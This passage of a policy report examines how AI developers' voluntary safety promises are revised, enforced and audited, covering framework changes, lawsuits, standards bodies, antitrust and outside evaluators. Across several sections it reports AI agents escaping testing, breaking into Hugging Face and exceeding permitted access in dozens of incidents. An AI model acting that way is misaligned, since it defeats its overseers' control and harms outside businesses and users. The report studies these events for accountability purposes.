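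A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. A high score needs just as much caution, since OpenAI scored highest about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The study mainly measures what companies disclose, and the researchers recommend that future commitments include disclosures that outsiders can verify.

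### Changes that companies do not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks how developers' safety promises change after publication. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. For twelve revisions, Zhu compared the old and new texts commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered how the promise bound the company, for example by reducing the number of models covered or replacing "must" with "may".

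Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and those eight made 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, a change was "silent" unless the account made clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction, and 64% of the changes were silent. Under a lenient standard, which also accepted a vague mention of the type of commitment, 30% were silent.

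| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
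| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | No account | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict standard, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

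Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020 to 2024. The new version compares it only with "historical rates" and gives no number, but the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The second leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in the changelog.

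The counts don't show how much each change matters. A company may have good reason to loosen a threshold that made no sense, and Meta's revision consisted mostly of 57 new commitments. The coding is also open to question. Claude models did much of it, so Anthropic's product helped assess Anthropic's documents, and Zhu was the only person who coded independently. Two other Claude models repeated part of the work and largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less on how well companies had announced those changes, mostly because they drew the line between a full and a partial announcement differently, so the lenient figure of 30% is safer.

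Existing rules do little about this problem. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A general sentence about "more flexible safeguards" might satisfy either rule without identifying which promises the company had loosened. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. They could also publish a marked-up copy of the old text, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions.

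### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

Even a promise that stays unchanged may require little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by strength, according to whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and compares the dangers covered with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

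The framework prioritizes testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues conclude that it requests tests for a small minority of the listed risks but does not require any. For example, OpenAI can choose whether to test for discrimination or fraud.

The framework also gives OpenAI's chief executive a lot of control. He or someone he designates decides what resources the work gets and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. He can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and this oversight was somewhat more independent than Coggins and colleagues suggest. They say the chief executive co-led the committee, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that he was leaving it and that an outside director would chair it.

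Their finding that the framework demands nothing reveals little about OpenAI in particular. They define a demand as something nobody can work around and note that the framework is only a PDF file, so any company's voluntary policy would fail their test. The finding about the chief executive is more informative, because OpenAI could have required him to get the committee's consent before overruling the safety group.

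OpenAI's chief executive might not have broken the framework even if he had ignored advice and released the model that the company cancelled in September 2026.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and was the policy's largest revision. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

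Anthropic was open about dropping the pledge. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. The new policy relies more on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

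The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Pausing would hurt it a great deal in a close race, and the new policy removes the promise in that situation.

Anthropic was less open about the details. Zhu found that its account of the revision did not disclose 58 of 86 material changes by the strict standard, or 27 by the lenient one. For example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, without identifying the change in its account. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.

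Anthropic can still choose to pause, and its leaders have pointed to voluntary pauses since then. But if it carries on in a close race, outsiders can no longer say it has broken a promise.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have better evidence on voluntary promises in the chemical industry, where they can compare what companies said with measured pollution. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes of practice on issues such as emissions and emergency planning. In its early years, the programme required no outside checks and set no penalties for members that fell short.

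*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that factories had to report to the federal government. It weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for size and type of business. The members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. Joining gave a company the programme's good name whether or not it cut its emissions.

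This comparison cannot show what members would have done without the programme, because companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have been the keenest to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for this by comparing similar plants inside and outside the programme. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants that had not joined. The trade association later required members to get outside certification, so these results mainly describe the programme without outside checks.

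Short and Toffel (2010) studied when voluntary promises work in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They followed American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

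This evidence suggests that a developer's promise is more reliable if an inspector regularly visits all the developers, and that the inspector should not start by threatening them. The White House Accord has no such inspector. The comparison with the chemical industry is limited because regulators could count tonnes of pollution at every plant, while nobody publishes a comparable count of safety failures at every AI developer.

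### How a safety statement becomes a deception claim

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because consumer law forbids companies from misleading people. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The video-call company Zoom told customers that it protected their calls with end-to-end encryption, but the FTC alleged that it kept keys that could give it access to their meetings. No law required Zoom to offer this encryption, but the FTC could act on the claim because Zoom had advertised it. The company settled in 2020 without admitting the allegations and agreed to run a security programme with outside assessments.

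How easily an official could challenge a developer's statement depends on its wording, as these invented examples show.

| Statement | What could make it deceptive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release." | The company released a model without the test. | Getting the company's records |
| "Our filters block dangerous requests." | The company's own tests showed that the filters often failed. | Deciding how many failures a reasonable customer would expect |
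| "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind." | The company never intended to pause. | Proving what it intended, since a later change of mind is not necessarily deception |
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Almost nothing | Courts usually treat such statements as opinion or advertising talk |

Vague ethical language has protected companies before. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics rules and left. The judges treated the published rules as aspirations, not as a guarantee that he would follow them. That case concerned investors, but a developer accused of misleading customers could make a similar argument about a loosely worded safety framework.

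Deception law is also a weak way to enforce safety promises because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy claims in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The law also focuses on customers, but a frontier model may harm people who never bought anything from the developer or read its promises. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on whether anyone there had believed OpenAI's statements about its tests.

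### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the suit the first by a state specifically over such attacks. Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

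The state relies on two laws that are older and more general than SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the attorney general needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that a particular person relied on it and lost money. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that OpenAI had in fact removed safeguards for these tests, and had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

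The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community and does not require a false promise. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. California's courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, although it limited the clean-up to homes built before 1951.

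NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of autonomous agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta spoke of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include both an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have visited and one that broke into a company.

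OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out" the company over a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. But Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

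No court had ruled on any of these claims by early December 2026. The case for deception will depend largely on what OpenAI said about its tests and what its managers knew at the time. NPR notes that the company has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The admission helps the state, but a judge would still have to compare it with particular public statements.

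OpenAI's point about other developers is a poor answer to the deception claim, because a company is responsible for its own statements whatever its rivals do. The point is more relevant to the nuisance claim, where OpenAI could argue that it took the same care as the rest of the industry. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they should not have. If California wins on nuisance, it will have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic and Meta.

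California wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI return money it gained through them, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. If the judge counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted thousands of separate communications.

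An injunction requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor experimental agents could matter more than the money, because only a court could change it, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its own framework. But judges have little experience with testing such agents, and the court might need an outside expert to check compliance.

### The FTC and the other states

Several authorities, including California, are looking at the developers' conduct. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law.

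The FTC is also part of an administration that has praised the industry's self-policing, so the states are a useful second set of enforcers. A separate group of states has pressed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

Several states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida was the first, suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they put speed and profit ahead of safety and encouraged harm, including suicide and violence, "while falsely assuring users it was safe". The suit makes ten claims in more than 80 pages (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Later in June, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on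 topics such as children, health data and chatbots that flatter their users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

At least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by mid-November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into the chatbot and would continue to improve it. These cases fit deception law better than the Hugging Face case, since the people allegedly harmed were often the users who had received the assurances. But the states may struggle to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide or attack.

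A company can also make its promises directly to an official. OpenAI reached an agreement with Bonta's office before it completed its change to a for-profit structure in 2025. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect the company's charitable mission (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). An official who has negotiated a promise can ask whether the company has kept it without first showing that the public was likely to be deceived. But the groups that care most about the promise have to persuade the official to act.

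### Would companies promise less?

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise, a careful lawyer may advise it to promise as little as possible. The company might then drop useful commitments along with empty ones, and the public would know less about what it does.

This happened to some extent after *Kasky v. Nike*. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike in 1998 over its statements about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that false advertising law could apply to such statements, even though Nike had made them in a public debate. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report, citing the case. It settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, with no ruling on whether its statements had been false.

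But Nike resumed its reports in 2005 and published a list of its suppliers' factories for the first time. The California ruling still stood, so the company evidently thought reporting was worth the legal risk. Customers and campaigners had kept asking about the factories. AI developers also have reasons to make safety promises, since hospitals and banks may want assurances before they buy a model.

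Zhu's figures allow a rough test of whether liability makes AI developers more cautious about making promises. If it does, their revisions should have weakened commitments more often after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the six revisions completed before then, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In the six completed afterwards, 72% did. This is slight evidence against such an effect, but twelve revisions are too few to settle the question, and the companies had known since September 2025 that the law was coming.

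The worry may be more serious for disclosures than for promises. California used OpenAI's published incident reports in its case, and another developer might respond by publishing less. Mint notes that OpenAI said in September it would err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If that policy mainly supplies evidence to prosecutors, OpenAI's lawyers will want to narrow it.

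Yet OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had left a good deal out. The company told the attorney general, who had the power to demand answers, about more than 80 incidents. That was more than it had ever disclosed publicly, according to NPR, and the lawsuit then revealed the number to the public.

Saying less also protects a developer only partly. One that promised nothing could still be sued for nuisance, or for negligence if its model injured someone. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework anyway. The law protects statements about risk made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an honest mistake need not lead to a penalty.

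SB 53 still lets developers choose the wording of their frameworks. A company that names a test and a threshold is much more likely to break its framework than one that writes "we will consider appropriate safeguards", so it faces more legal risk. A legislature could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to name its tests and thresholds.

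## Who should write the technical standards?

If a legislature made developers name their tests, they could still choose different ones, and nobody could compare the results. Two companies might both report that they had tested whether a model helps users make a virus more contagious. One might have asked the model a hundred direct questions with its filters on, while the other had biologists spend a month splitting the request into harmless-looking steps with the filters off.

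A technical standard is a document that settles such details so that different people do the same job in the same way. A standard for this test might specify the number of attempts, whether the filters are on, and who grades the answers. It might also set a pass mark, although that means deciding how much danger the public should accept.

### How a recognised body makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, usually that country's own standards body. It writes AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a joint committee called SC 42. The process normally runs like this:

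1. A member proposes a standard, and the committee votes on whether to start work.
2. Experts nominated by the members write a draft, and the committee comments on it.
3. The national bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
4. A national body that thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal.

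Companies, universities and consumer groups can usually take part through their national body, though they must pay for their own staff time and travel. Consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point after the committee has tried to reconcile the views, even if not everyone agrees.

Recognised bodies also try to balance the interests on a committee. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, suggests that no single interest, such as manufacturers, hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

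Open membership can let one industry control a vote if a standards body doesn't balance the interests of its members. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to let builders run electrical wires through plastic pipes. Anyone who joined the association could vote at its annual meeting, so makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote no. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the company was not immune from the antitrust claim.

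All this takes time. ISO says a standard usually needs about three years from proposal to publication.

### How a standard gains legal force

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union uses them more systematically than most jurisdictions. Its product laws set general aims, such as making toys safe for children, and the European Commission then asks a recognised body to write the details. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a harmonised standard.

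Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A toy maker can ignore the standard and prove safety another way, but that is usually slower and riskier. So in practice a harmonised standard decides much of what the law requires. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the public therefore had an overriding interest in free access to toy-safety standards that publishers normally sell.

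The AI Act uses the same system. It lets frontier developers rely on the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard for their models exists, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies don't produce one.

American law has no general presumption of this kind. But a Texas law gives companies a possible defence if they follow the risk management guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a court may treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. A document that three leading developers agreed on might well count as industry-consensus best practice, even though no public official had approved it.

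### What the established bodies have finished

| Body | Finished | Unfinished or late |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC's AI committee, SC 42 | Standards on AI terms (2022), risk management and management systems (2023), and impact assessments and the bodies that certify companies (2025) | These standards do not set tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | First draft standard for the AI Act sent out for public comment in October 2025 | The Commission wanted the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025; the two bodies later aimed for the end of 2026 |
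| NIST, which includes CAISI | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and an addition on generative AI (2024) | Guidance on preventing misuse of frontier models had reached a second draft by January 2025 |

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was certified to the standard. Certification shows that a company has a process for dealing with risks, but a company with a good process could still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

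Because the European standards were late, companies would have had to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before they knew which standards would satisfy them. This was a main reason why the EU postponed those duties. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let small groups finish some of the drafts and to skip the final vote on any draft that had already passed the public enquiry. That saves months but removes one of the steps that make a recognised body's standards easier to accept.

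NIST is a government agency. It publishes drafts of its AI guidance and takes comments, but decides on the final text itself, so the guidance is not a consensus standard. This process is faster than ISO's, but a new administration can change the agency's priorities.

### The developers' own bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The non-profit funds outside research and publishes technical reports on testing. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) found very few public details of how this sharing works. Members can learn from each other's mistakes, but a hospital that uses an affected model may never hear of the problem.

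The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be more ambitious. On the record, OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and The Straits Times traces the idea to Hassabis's July proposal. Almost everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters:

- **Origins:** The three companies were already talking before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.
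- **Timetable:** They hope to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.
- **Leaders:** Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* names Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, a former Biden official, as people considered for chief executive. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. 李 adds that the working group had not approached some of the candidates.
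- **Scope:** SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need testing. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standards later. The founders had not settled who could become a member.
- **Enforcement:** Stan notes that nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

The list of possible leaders looks politically balanced, but the reports describe no voting rules, no seats for users or consumer groups, and no right of appeal. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, knows the subject well but has ties to both OpenAI, a company SAFA was meant to judge, and CAISI, the agency whose work SAFA might duplicate. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI.

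The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 instead stresses public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Hadas Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) says Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to find a consensus in the industry before the government became involved, which they will struggle to show without Meta.

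SAFA was still a plan in early December. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of Google DeepMind and said he would spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed a set of AI principles launched by King Charles at Buckingham Palace and said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also sent representatives. The principles are not meant to shape regulation and leave open who should write the tests.

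### Speed against balance

The best argument for SAFA is that developers know things that outsiders don't and can act on them quickly. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. If ISO had begun work that month on a standard for isolating such agents, the standard would normally have appeared in 2029. The engineers who investigated the escape could probably write a usable first version in weeks.

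Recognised bodies also depend on company experts. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI Act's standards worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups rarely have engineers to spare for years of meetings. But a small company or a consumer group can see a recognised body's draft, object to it, and make the committee deal with the objection. Nobody outside SAFA's three founders is known to have that right.

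Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reports.

Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, so it has its own reasons to want lighter rules. But according to BetaKit, it also joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call, whose signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Gomez's complaint is therefore harder to dismiss as opposition to standards in general.

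A standard can also favour its authors without bad intent. Suppose SAFA required developers to monitor every account for signs of misuse. OpenAI already does this, but a developer of an open model can't, because people download the model and run it on their own computers. The standard would exclude open models, even those too weak to be dangerous. Or suppose a full set of tests cost $3 million per model (an invented figure). Google could easily afford this, but a small developer might have to cancel a release. Both rules might still be justified for the most dangerous models, but the people they would burden should have a say in which models they cover.

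SAFA could keep much of its speed by publishing a trial version quickly and then handing it to a recognised body. ISO and IEC's joint technical committee lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly for a vote by national standards bodies. The Linux Foundation used this route for SPDX, a format for listing software components, which became an international standard in 2021. Until the vote on SAFA's text, a regulator could treat the text as useful evidence without presuming that a company following it had obeyed the law. A legislature or an agency should still set the pass mark, even if the test is good.

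### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law limits agreements between rivals because customers usually suffer when competitors stop competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against the harm.

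An agreement on how to test a model would probably fall under the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would survive it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models without any special permission. A joint slowdown is harder to defend because it limits output. Felstead compares four versions of a pause, taken from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

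| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to stop when any of their models fails a test | High, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor and stops when the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed | Still considerable, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
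| A law requires the pause | None |

Saving lives might not be a defence under antitrust law either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that agencies should not treat other kinds of benefit as offsetting harm to competition.

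Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one when the three companies talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The two requests are very different because sharing a way to break through a filter reveals little about a company's business plans, while sharing a release calendar lets each company see when it can safely ease off.

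There are several proposals for relief:

- **An exemption for sharing information.** The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would protect exchanges meant to prevent or investigate risks from frontier models. It follows a 2015 law on cybersecurity threats.
- **A change to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This 1993 law already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute products. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
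- **New guidance.** The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They could replace them or issue a statement on AI safety like the one they published on cybersecurity in 2014.
- **A business review letter.** Companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue.

Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Ashley Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The idea has since met resistance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety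 Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust head, thinks existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby, so one might have expected its panel to be more sympathetic to the companies' request.

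Guidance gives companies only partial protection. A business review letter states what the department intends at the time, and the department can change its mind. State attorneys general and private companies can sue anyway, and a successful private plaintiff can normally recover three times its losses. A cautious developer might therefore avoid useful cooperation even if it would probably win in court. But an exemption broad enough to remove that fear could also protect a deal between three companies to delay a cheaper rival. If a slowdown is necessary, a law requiring one would remove the antitrust risk and let elected politicians decide how long it should last.

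Congress already offers some antitrust protection, but only for developing standards. Since 2004, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has guaranteed that organisations developing standards are judged under the rule of reason, and has limited the damages they may owe if they notify the government of their work. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, consensus and a way to appeal. SAFA would be legally safer if it gave Cohere, open-source developers and customers a real part in its decisions. The protection covers only the organisation, though, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still be sued for what they agreed in its meetings.

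## Can evaluators whom the developer admits hold it to account?

Even with a good standard, someone has to run the test, and only the developer can let outsiders run it on a model that is still in training. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems or staff. Each company chose its own evaluators. To hold a developer to account, evaluators also need to see the evidence, talk to the people who produced it and publish their findings, and someone has to act on those findings.

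Earlier evaluators had less access. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangement with them.

By the spring of 2026 METR was also reading confidential documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could not veto the report, but they decided which non-public facts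 it could contain. A reviewer with this kind of access can question a company's documents but may never learn about information missing from them.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked there for six days in total. According to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, they had only two days at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. METR took no payment for the work.

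Three people could not read all the records in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Mistakes by these agents could therefore have ended up in the team's account of what OpenAI's agents did.

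METR had described a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would also examine whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months. Six days were enough only for a narrower inquiry, which METR thought could establish basic facts sooner.

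The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports friction inside OpenAI over how much METR could see. Mia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

Even so, the team published a detailed account of a serious failure at OpenAI, the company that had let it in. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September. Senators can demand documents and write laws, so by letting the team in, OpenAI indirectly provided evidence to people with power over it.

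A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The reader suggested that if developers refused, a law could compel them to grant it after serious enough incidents. The Board also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but it can subpoena records and decides for itself what caused a crash.

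### The September promise and the signed terms

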